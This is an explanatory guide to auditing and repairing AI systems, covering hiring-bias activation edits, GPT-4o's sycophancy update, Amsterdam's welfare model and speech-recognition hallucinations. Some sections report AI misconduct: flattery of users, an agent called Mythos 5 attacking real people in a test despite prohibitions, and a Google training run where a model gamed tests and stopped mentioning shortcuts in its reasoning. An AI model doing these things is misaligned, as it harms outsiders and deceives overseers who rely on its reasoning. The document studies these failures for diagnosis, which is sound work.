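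Influence functions are less reliable for large neural networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation of the method on language models with up to 52 billion weights. For the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share an idea with the output rather than its wording, but influence fell to almost nothing when key phrases appeared in the opposite order. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the method performed poorly in most of their tests.

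A simpler approach is to search the training data for the output's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this within seconds across trillions of words and word fragments, for models whose training data is public. A match can show that the training data contained a false claim or a private address, but not that the matching passage caused the output, since the model may have learned the same thing from thousands of other pages.

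Both kinds of tracing are therefore better for finding examples that may have caused a failure than for proving that they did. To confirm the cause, an engineer can remove the suspected examples, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of removing an equal number of random examples. For a large language model, this test may be affordable only for the last stage of training. Outside auditors of closed models usually can't run it.

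### Inside the model

An engineer with access to a model's internals can test a suspected cause without retraining by changing the model's activations while it processes an input. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this approach on language models that decide which job applicants to interview.

Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks got the same result with simple prompts. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the instructions not to discriminate still in place, the gap in interview rates between otherwise identical Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, an open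 model. Adding details about Meta produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The praise for diversity in Meta's description of its culture is unlikely to be the cause, because the gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted all such phrases.

They next tested whether the gap depended on how the models represented race and gender internally. They took a separate set of invented scenarios and calculated the average activations for Black and white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, roughly a scale on which the model places people by race. They then moved every activation to the midpoint of that scale:

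*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction and *b* is the midpoint. If white candidates averaged −2 on the scale and Black candidates averaged 4, the edit would set every candidate's value to 1 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

The researchers tested the edit on four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumés gave no name and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly white college. This is fairly good evidence that race was part of the cause. A college can also signal prestige, but the researchers had found the direction using different clues in different scenarios.

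The edits don't seem to have reduced the gap by damaging the models so badly that they judged everyone at random. In settings that had shown no bias before the edits, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 model, and 3.7 for the smaller one.

The experiment does not explain how training led the models to treat race this way. It covered only Black and white men and women, and its prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions. Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer should therefore repeat the diagnosis on its own prompts before assuming it has the same problem.

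### Training incentives

Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the scores favour the wrong behaviour, the model learns it. A developer can confirm this kind of cause by retraining the model with a different scoring system.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

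OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations and a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

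For example, suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, even though the quality and approval scores are the same. A small increase in the weight on approval would have done no visible harm, because the honest answer would still have won.

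OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But other testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. The release process had no test for flattery, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those results and later called this the wrong decision.

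The users' approval was weak evidence that the update was safe. The new score rewarded answers that users liked, and the trial measured much the same thing, so a flattering model would do well on both. The testers' complaints, though vague, were more informative because they judged the model by a different standard.

The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the new score. That test would have been informative because trying each change alone can miss causes that work only in combination. With three changes, a developer can train all eight combinations and compare them. Starting from the faulty version and leaving out one change at a time takes fewer training runs. If the flattery goes away whichever change is left out, the combination caused it.

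### Replaying an incident

When an agent does something harmful during a long task, an investigator can reconstruct the situation just before the harmful action, change one fact and let the agent continue. Repeating this many times shows whether that fact affects what the agent does. Järviniemi and colleagues used this method to investigate Mythos 5's attempt to attack real people during the July 2026 test.

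The model had described its targets as simulated, so the most charitable explanation was that it had mistaken real targets for simulated ones and would otherwise have stopped. The researchers tested this by changing the information the model had about one target, a software developer.

An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the harmful step and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the developer was a real person unconnected to the test. The model then continued from the summary, while a second AI system without internet access simulated everything outside the model. They ran each of nine versions of the summary 25 times and counted preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action as misconduct.

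| Possible explanation | Change to the summary | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes mislabelled real people as simulated | Neutral wording in place of the labels | Misconduct continued |
| It lacked evidence that the developer was real | 16 added pieces of information | Misconduct in all 25 runs |
| Nothing in its notes told it to stop | The same information plus an explicit prohibition | Misconduct in 3 of 25 runs |

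*What the replays changed and what happened.*

The added facts made no difference to the rate of misconduct. With 25 failures in 25 runs, the true rate is very probably at least 89%. This greatly weakens the explanation that the model only lacked information. The prohibition worked much better, but 3 failures in 25 runs is still a lot for a model given a direct order, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

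The researchers also questioned the model directly from the same starting point. After about four additions, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. Yet when they let it proceed with the task, it continued. So the model could draw the right conclusion from the evidence but often didn't act on it.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the likely cause is motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for the developer being simulated, and none for the developer being real. For example, Mythos 5 often pointed out that the developer's project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. Mythos 5 gave such invalid arguments more often than the other models tested, including less capable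 ones from the same company, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. It also said more often that the developer was simulated as the task went on, even though the evidence didn't support this.

That last result leaves some room for the honest-mistake explanation, because the model may have reasoned its way to a false belief while working. Its answers to direct questions don't establish what it believed when it acted. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, instead of whether a real person would come to harm, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

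To test whether the problem went beyond one incident, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and each of the others in 8% or fewer. A low rate didn't always mean that a model respected the limits. GPT-5.5 never completed an attempt, mostly because of practical obstacles. Opus 5, at 1%, mostly gave the harm or the limits of the task as its reason for not attacking. An engineer who looked only at the rates might conclude that GPT-5.5 needed no repair, even though it might behave worse in a setting with fewer obstacles.

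The replays don't show how the fault got into the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded completed tasks even when the reasoning was invalid, but they had no detailed information about the training. To test this, Anthropic would have to change the rewards and retrain the model. The researchers also found that some models suspected they were in a simulation, so they left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results.

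### Do explanation tools help people find bugs?

Companies sell and researchers publish many tools meant to explain a model's decisions, for example by highlighting the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. Experimental evidence is mixed on whether these tools help people spot faults, as their supporters say they do.

The best-known evidence that explanations can help people spot a model's flaws comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. They deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the relevant parts of each picture,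 only three still trusted the model, and 25 mentioned snow.

The effect is large, but the same students answered before and after, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. Snow is also easy to recognise once somebody highlights it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed people explanations from models with various planted faults and asked whether they would recommend each model. Participants relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right and failed to identify the faulty models from the explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations helped little when people didn't already know what fault to look for, especially when the fault involved something hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some tools also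 pointed to a fault in models that didn't have it.

These results are reasonably consistent. Explanations can help when the fault is visible and a person can recognise it, but they are a poor way to search for unknown faults. AuditBench also supports this, since its AI investigator did best with a black-box tool.

Language models can also explain their decisions in words, which is convenient but can mislead. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed only the candidate's race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a reviewer who read only that reasoning would have found nothing wrong. In the AISI replays, the models' reasoning was essential to the investigation, but the models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they continued the attack.

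An engineer should use an explanation to form a hypothesis and then test it by changing the system or its input. If an explanation tool highlights snow in pictures, the engineer can remove the snow and see whether the predictions change. An organisation thinking of buying such a tool can test whether it helps by planting a known fault in a copy of its model, giving the tool to a random half of its engineers and comparing how many in each half find the fault.

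## Repairing a failure and checking that the repair holds

The repair that removes the cause of a failure is often slow, so an organisation may also need a quick one to stop the harm. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, for example, OpenAI changed the system prompt within days and then restored the previous version of the model. Neither step corrected the training that had caused the problem.

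### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it fits | Cost | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target or data | The model learned to predict the wrong thing, or saw too few cases of some kind | Collecting data, then retraining | Errors move to groups that nobody rebalanced |
| Retrain with different rewards | Training rewarded the bad behaviour | Computing time and a full retest | Other behaviour changes too |
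| Adjust a threshold | The scores are useful but the cut-off is wrong | Very little | Fewer false alarms mean more misses, or the reverse |
| Edit the model's internals | Engineers have found what inside the model drives the failure | Specialist staff and access to the weights | Outputs can get worse while the internals look better |
| Change instructions or filters | Someone can describe the bad behaviour in words | Hours of work | The system refuses harmless requests, and new wording gets past the filter |
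| Alter the human procedure | Staff misread the output or trust it too much | Training and staff time | Decisions take longer, and old habits return |
| Restrict the use | The system fails only in a known slice | Lost service for that slice | The people excluded need another route |
| Roll back | A new version caused the failure | Lost improvements | Old faults return |
| Withdraw | No affordable repair meets the standard | The money already spent | The replacement may be no fairer |

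*Common repairs and what tends to go wrong with them.*

Changing a threshold is an attractive repair because it's easy and works even on a model that the organisation can't retrain. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested a tool that sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise selection rates. The tool narrowed the gap in nine of 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of four cases where it had been below five. Tiny groups explain most of the failures among the 14. One group in the test data consisted of a single defendant, so one changed decision could move its rate from 0% to 100%. When only groups of at least 30 people were counted, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 cases. An engineer should therefore measure the gap properly before trying to close it, and leave a small one alone. Separate thresholds can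 also be illegal for employers in the United States, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores for different races in employment tests.

The ratio between groups can also improve while the service gets worse. In the same study, a model that predicted which borrowers would default flagged people in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the adjustment the ratio was 0.97, which is close to equal. But the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4%, although only 20% of borrowers in the data had defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in what the tool maximised, not from the fairness constraint. A lender that reported only the ratio would be claiming success while turning away many more people who would have repaid.

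Organisations that buy a system from a vendor can often change only its outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six repairs that work this way, using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. Their model predicted which students would succeed, so that advisers could contact the rest. The researchers built the model themselves but treated it as if a vendor controlled it.

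Two of the repairs favoured the group that was already ahead, because the researchers' versions treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were fewer than domestic students, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One repair changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The share of struggling international students wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, and advisers would not contact these students. Another repair brought every group's predicted success rate close to 50% by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, that would mean 100 flagged students per adviser.

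McConvey and colleagues then reran the two misdirected repairs, defining disadvantage by the model's predictions instead of by group size. One repair no longer changed anything. The other cut the gap between domestic and international students from 16.1 points to 8.6, but missed more domestic students who were struggling. These results come from one college, and other versions of the repairs might do better. They still show why an organisation has to decide which group needs help, and how a mistake harms that group, before it uses software to redistribute the mistakes.

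Editing a model's internals can reduce bias in its outputs or increase it. Karvonen and Marks shrank racial gaps in hiring decisions by editing a model's activations. *Fair on the Surface* (2026) used a similar edit on two language models that make recommendations. The edit cut a measure of gender bias inside the models by a factor of three to eight, but bias in the recommendations rose in every condition tested. Such an edit may be worth trying, but auditors have to measure bias in the outputs to tell whether it worked.

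Instructions are best as a stopgap, since even an explicit prohibition did not always stop the model in the replays of Mythos 5's attack. Combining repairs can also help. *FairSelect* (2026) compared repairs at several stages of a model's development and found that combinations generally reduced disparities more than single repairs did. Single methods did well on data designed to match their assumptions, but real failures seldom match those assumptions so closely.

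### Testing the repair

Suppose the hiring tool from the previous section ignored jobs before a career break, and engineers have rewritten the program that reads résumés. They can check the repair in four steps.

1. Rerun the failed test on the same applicants.
2. Test fresh applicants with career breaks.
3. Check other groups and tasks for new harm.
4. Release the new version to a few users before everyone else.

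Rerunning the test that failed shows whether the repair had any effect. If the failure was intermittent, the engineers need many clean runs, for example about 300 to show that the failure rate is now below 1%.

Testing a repair on fresh cases matters because engineers can fix the examples they have without fixing the underlying fault. In the threshold study, one model for predicting students' results had a gap of 24 points between the sexes. When the tool chose thresholds using the same records that had trained the model, the gap on new students grew to 36 points. When it used records the model had not seen, the gap fell to less than one point. The exact figures are uncertain because the data covered only 395 students, but it is easy to avoid reusing the training records.

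For the third step, engineers need a list, written before the repair, of what must not get worse and by how much. The new résumé program might count overlapping jobs twice, for example, which would favour people who have held several part-time jobs at once. Engineers should also keep a permanent test for every failure they fix, because later changes can bring old faults back. They should look beyond the original complaint too. When the face classifiers were retested, companies that had nearly closed the gap in guessing sex still had a large one in guessing age.

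A staged release can begin in "shadow mode", in which the new version processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. The organisation then gives it to a small random sample of users and compares them with users of the old version. Volunteers are easier to find but less typical of users as a whole. If the old version mishandles 2% of cases and the new one 3%, the trial needs about 3,800 cases on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a trial of that size would probably miss a failure that affects one case in 10,000. Before the trial begins, someone should have the authority to stop it, a written rule for when to do so and a working copy of the old version.

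### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam did most of this and still had to abandon its model, Smart Check. The city began designing it in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that did not include gender, nationality or age.

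The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. It chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which draws on the city's code and on results the city calculated for the newsroom, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones. The rate for people with non-Western nationalities was almost double that for people with Western ones. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they, unlike the model, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

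Engineers repaired the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among the other cases. The model then learned a weaker link between nationality and wrongdoing, and on the test data the gap between the two nationality groups nearly vanished. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for that gap.

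From June to August 2023 the city used the repaired model on real applications, nearly 1,600 in all.

| | First model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Almost equal | Dutch applicants more likely |
| Sex | Men 14% more likely | No attempt to correct it | Women 22% more likely |
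| Use of investigators | No consequences for applicants | Apparently 20% more accurate than caseworkers | More investigations, with little or no gain in accuracy |

*Smart Check's results at each stage.*

That November Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council he was stopping the pilot. By then the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

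One fairly clear reason for the poor performance is that the past cases in the training data were very different from typical welfare applicants. More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold for flagging was too low, which the city could easily have corrected.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some fairness measures drift when the base rates within groups change, even if the model stays the same. Amsterdam's chosen measure, the share of a group that the model wrongly flags, can drift this way because it equals the group's false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did not merit investigation. The first model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and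 43.88% of those who did not merit investigation. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that only 40% of non-Dutch applicants in those data did not merit investigation. The same calculation gives 53% for Dutch applicants.

Equalising the city's measure on those data would require the model's false positive rate to be about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants. If 93% of both groups had done nothing wrong in the pilot, non-Dutch applicants would therefore have been about 30% worse off. The pilot found bias in the other direction, so changing base rates can't fully explain this. The applicants may have differed in other ways, and the city admitted that its staff's labels were partly subjective.

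Chance may have contributed too. If the 1,600 applications came equally from men and women, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of the women and 16.4% of the men, the women's error rate would be 22% higher. But *z* would be only about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model. Stopping was still reasonable because, even if the new bias was partly noise, the model was sending more people to investigators without finding errors more reliably, so it had failed at its main purpose. But withdrawing the model returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this was "a bit like no decision". The city also couldn't compare the model with the caseworkers, because the model had fully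 replaced their screening during the pilot. Sending a random half of the applications to each would have allowed a direct comparison and given the city a way to act on the caseworkers' bias as well.

### A fault that learned to keep quiet

Amsterdam's repair failed on new people, but a repair can also fail by removing only the sign engineers used to detect the fault. In October 2026 Google described an example from a small training run that was not part of any product. The model sometimes took shortcuts, earning credit for a task without properly doing it. A programming model can do this by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

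Google meant to penalise the shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this rise as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

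Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that the number grew by the same 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

*An illustration based on Google's percentages.*

The 61% refers to how often suspicious words appeared, so someone who only counted those words would see a dramatic improvement, while someone who only read the reasoning would see a modest one. Meanwhile, the number of shortcuts that a reader of the reasoning could not catch would have quadrupled.

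In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It is less clear whether the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts, because a model can learn more of them during training without a penalty. One small run also can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

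Auditors should judge a repair by a measure that the repair does not act on. Google's engineers could compare the reasoning with the finished solutions. For programming tasks, they could also run the code on hidden test cases and penalise failures there, without penalising the reasoning, so that people can still learn from it. Similarly, if a bank makes its complaints form harder to find, it will receive fewer complaints about its loan software, and an auditor who tracks only complaints will conclude that the software has improved.

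### Monitoring after release

A repair that passes every test can still stop working when the users, the model or the staff change. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank a great deal in five years without any documented change to the software, and it could as easily have grown. A monitoring plan should therefore specify what to measure, how often, and what result requires action. For the hiring tool, it might look like this:

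| Measure | How often | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate for each group | Monthly, if there are enough applicants | Investigate if a group shows adverse impact two months in a row |
| Error rates for each group | Quarterly, on a random sample that people recheck | Investigate if the gap exceeds the audit's limit |
| Mix of applicants, and share with no recorded group | Monthly | Repeat the audit's main tests after a large shift |
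| Share of recommendations that recruiters overrule | Monthly | Interview recruiters if it falls near zero or doubles |
| Complaints and appeals | Weekly | Pause the tool after one credible report of grave harm |
| Model version, threshold and instructions | At every change | Retest before release |

*An invented monitoring plan.*

The frequency of checks should depend on the number of cases. If a group has ten applicants a week, weekly results will mostly reflect chance, so it makes more sense to combine several weeks of data.

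Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose an employer compares 20 groups with the average every month and flags any difference that is significant at the 5% level. Even if the tool treats everyone equally, about 12 of the year's 240 checks will raise an alarm. If the checks are independent, 64% of months will have at least one. Staff who investigate a dozen false alarms in a year may well ignore the next alarm, even though it could be real.

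A stricter significance level reduces false alarms, as corrections for many comparisons do in a single audit, but it also makes real problems harder to detect. To expect only one false alarm a year, the employer would need a level of about 0.4%. If one group's selection rate fell to 40% while a comparison group's stayed at 50%, with 500 applicants a month in each, a monthly check would detect the gap 89% of the time at the 5% level and 62% of the time at 0.4%. Requiring a significant result two months in a row at the 5% level would cut false alarms to about 0.6 a year, but the employer would have to wait at least two months to act. That delay is acceptable for a modest gap in interviews but not for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, where one confirmed case should be enough to prompt action.

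Detecting small, persistent gaps calls for a method that adds up evidence over time. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses CUSUM (cumulative sum). It adds up the amount by which each measured gap exceeds 11 percentage points (an allowed gap of 10 plus a margin of one) and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. With monthly checks, a steady gap of 13 points adds two each month and triggers the alarm in the sixth month. A gap of 25 points adds 14 and triggers it at once. In the usual version, months with a gap below 11 points reduce the running total, though never below zero.

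In the study's simulation, the monitor flagged nine of 21 repaired models almost immediately because the repair had never brought their gaps down to 10 points. One of these gaps had fallen from 29 points to 19, which would have looked like a success in a before-and-after comparison. The later deterioration that the monitor had to detect was artificial, so the study shows how the method behaves but not how often real systems get worse.

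### What the audit report should contain

Readers can check an audit only if the report includes the material they need. For each group, Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the counts of correct flags, wrong flags, correct passes and missed cases. Anyone can use these four counts to calculate every error rate, including those the city had chosen not to equalise, without learning anything about an individual. The base rates above came from figures of this kind.

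A good report contains:

- the question, the standard and the pass mark, with the date on which the auditor set them
- the system's version, threshold, instructions and other settings, and how people used its output
- who paid the auditor, what access the auditor had and what the company withheld
- where the data came from, the dates they cover, what the auditor excluded, and how many people had no recorded group
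- the counts behind every rate and ratio, with the uncertainty and the number of comparisons tried
- the code, or a description exact enough to repeat the test
- the likely cause of each failure, the evidence for it, the repair, and the results of retesting, including anything that got worse
- what the audit did not cover, and which changes to the system would make it out of date

Tests can be hard to repeat. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding. The conclusions stayed the same, but if the results had been closer, an outsider would have had trouble telling which conclusion was right. In the threshold study, the fairness tool made some choices at random, so otherwise identical runs gave different answers until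 the researcher fixed the random seed. Auditors should save a protected copy of the data, the code and any random seeds.

The full report should go to the engineers who can repair the system and to an executive who can stop it. If the developer and the deployer are different organisations, both need it, and so do other customers using the same product. A regulator with power over the system should be told promptly about serious failures, which didn't happen with the British police's face search. The public should get a version without personal data, trade secrets or instructions for exploiting an unfixed fault. Giving the company a short, fixed period to respond before publication, as Gender Shades did, lets it correct errors but not suppress the findings.

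The people a system judges also need to learn the result, in language they can use. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who in March 2022 called for an end to the experiment. The city also listed Smart Check in a public register. The entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city abandoned the pilot, still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than staff and omits the pilot's findings.

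## Why each new technology needs its own audit

Amsterdam's register entry is out of date because nobody revised it after the pilot. An audit can go out of date even if the auditors did everything right, because the technology changes after they finish. A new technology can fail in ways the old test doesn't measure, affect people the old sample left out, or divide responsibility among more organisations. Auditors therefore have to check whether the old methods are still enough for each new product, though not every product will need new ones.

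### Speech recognition before and after Whisper

Speech recognition is a good example because researchers audited it before and after the technique changed. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software substitutes, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. If someone says ten words and the software gets one wrong and leaves out another, the rate is 0.2.

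*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) used this measure to test systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The study took interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans and matched 2,141 snippets from each group by the speaker's age and sex and the snippet's length. It compared the software's transcripts with those of human experts. The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and all five systems had a large gap. If an error rate above 0.5 makes a transcript unusable, 23% of Black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of white speakers'.

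The white speakers all lived in California, the Black speakers lived in three places in the eastern United States, and the recordings came from two separate projects, so differences in recording might explain part of the gap. But snippets with more features of African American English tended to have higher error rates. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, the error rate was close to that of the white Californians. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. The researchers concluded that the problem was in how the software interpreted sounds, rather than in how it predicted words.

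OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in September 2022, and OpenAI's tests showed it was more accurate than its competitors. Whisper generates a transcript piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes a reply, so it can produce fluent text that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in spring 2023. Of these, 5,335 came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest came from people without it.

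The researchers ran each recording through Whisper twice, because invented text usually differed from one run to the next. They hand-checked the recordings whose two transcripts disagreed and contained more words than the person had said. They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an underestimate, since the method misses invented text that was the same both times. One speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a man and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness.

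This fault barely shows up in a word error rate. Suppose that every recording is 15 words long and the software adds 15 invented words to 1.4% of them. The error rate rises by only 1.4 percentage points. A competing product that instead made small, harmless mistakes in another 2% of words would score worse, although a doctor would much prefer its transcripts.

The old sample would not have been enough either. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of people without it, probably because people with aphasia pause for longer. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six services on transcripts from October 2023 and found error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. Whisper ranked third for people with a mild type of aphasia and last for those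 with the most severe type, so a stroke clinic that chose a service by its average score could easily pick one that performs poorly for its patients with severe aphasia.

Even the rules for cleaning up transcripts affected the ranking. Whisper ranked above Amazon's service when the researchers kept most hesitations and repetitions, and below it when they removed them. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about this preferred the cleaned version. Most auditors don't ask anyone, though six people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia.

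Responsibility for Whisper's errors is also divided. Mei and colleagues cite a press investigation into Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, which had transcribed over 7 million doctor visits. An error such as listing a drug that nobody mentioned would involve OpenAI, which made the model, Nabla, which made the product, and the hospital, which put the note in the patient's record. Developers have also trained other models on Whisper's transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out, so its faults can spread to products that don't contain Whisper.

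### Where speech recognition stands now

OpenAI seems to have fixed most of the problems the researchers found. In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still resulted in invented text. Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop, because 125 of the 187 had failed in both earlier runs.

Whisper also invents text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88% for the same model on different recordings. The rate evidently depends on which sounds the testers choose, so neither figure predicts how often a medical note will contain invented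 text.

In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues thought the problem was specific to OpenAI, because they found no comparable invented text when they ran the 187 recordings through products from five other companies. That comparison favoured the competitors, since the researchers had chosen the recordings because Whisper failed on them. The problem is no longer limited to OpenAI. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four other speech models, which wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise recordings. Its researchers chose the recordings and were promoting their own system, which scored 4.5%, but that is little reason to doubt that the other models invent text too.

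Performance gaps between accents have persisted too. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that fared worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. Choosing the worst accent makes the gaps larger than most speakers would experience, but it doesn't explain why they have lasted.

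Newer systems were sometimes much worse for particular speakers. For one African accent, the error rate was 65 percentage points higher with a Meta system from 2023 than with an earlier version of Whisper. These are separate products, and Meta built its system mainly to cover more languages. But a customer who switched from Whisper to Meta's system without testing it on those speakers would not have expected the increase in errors.

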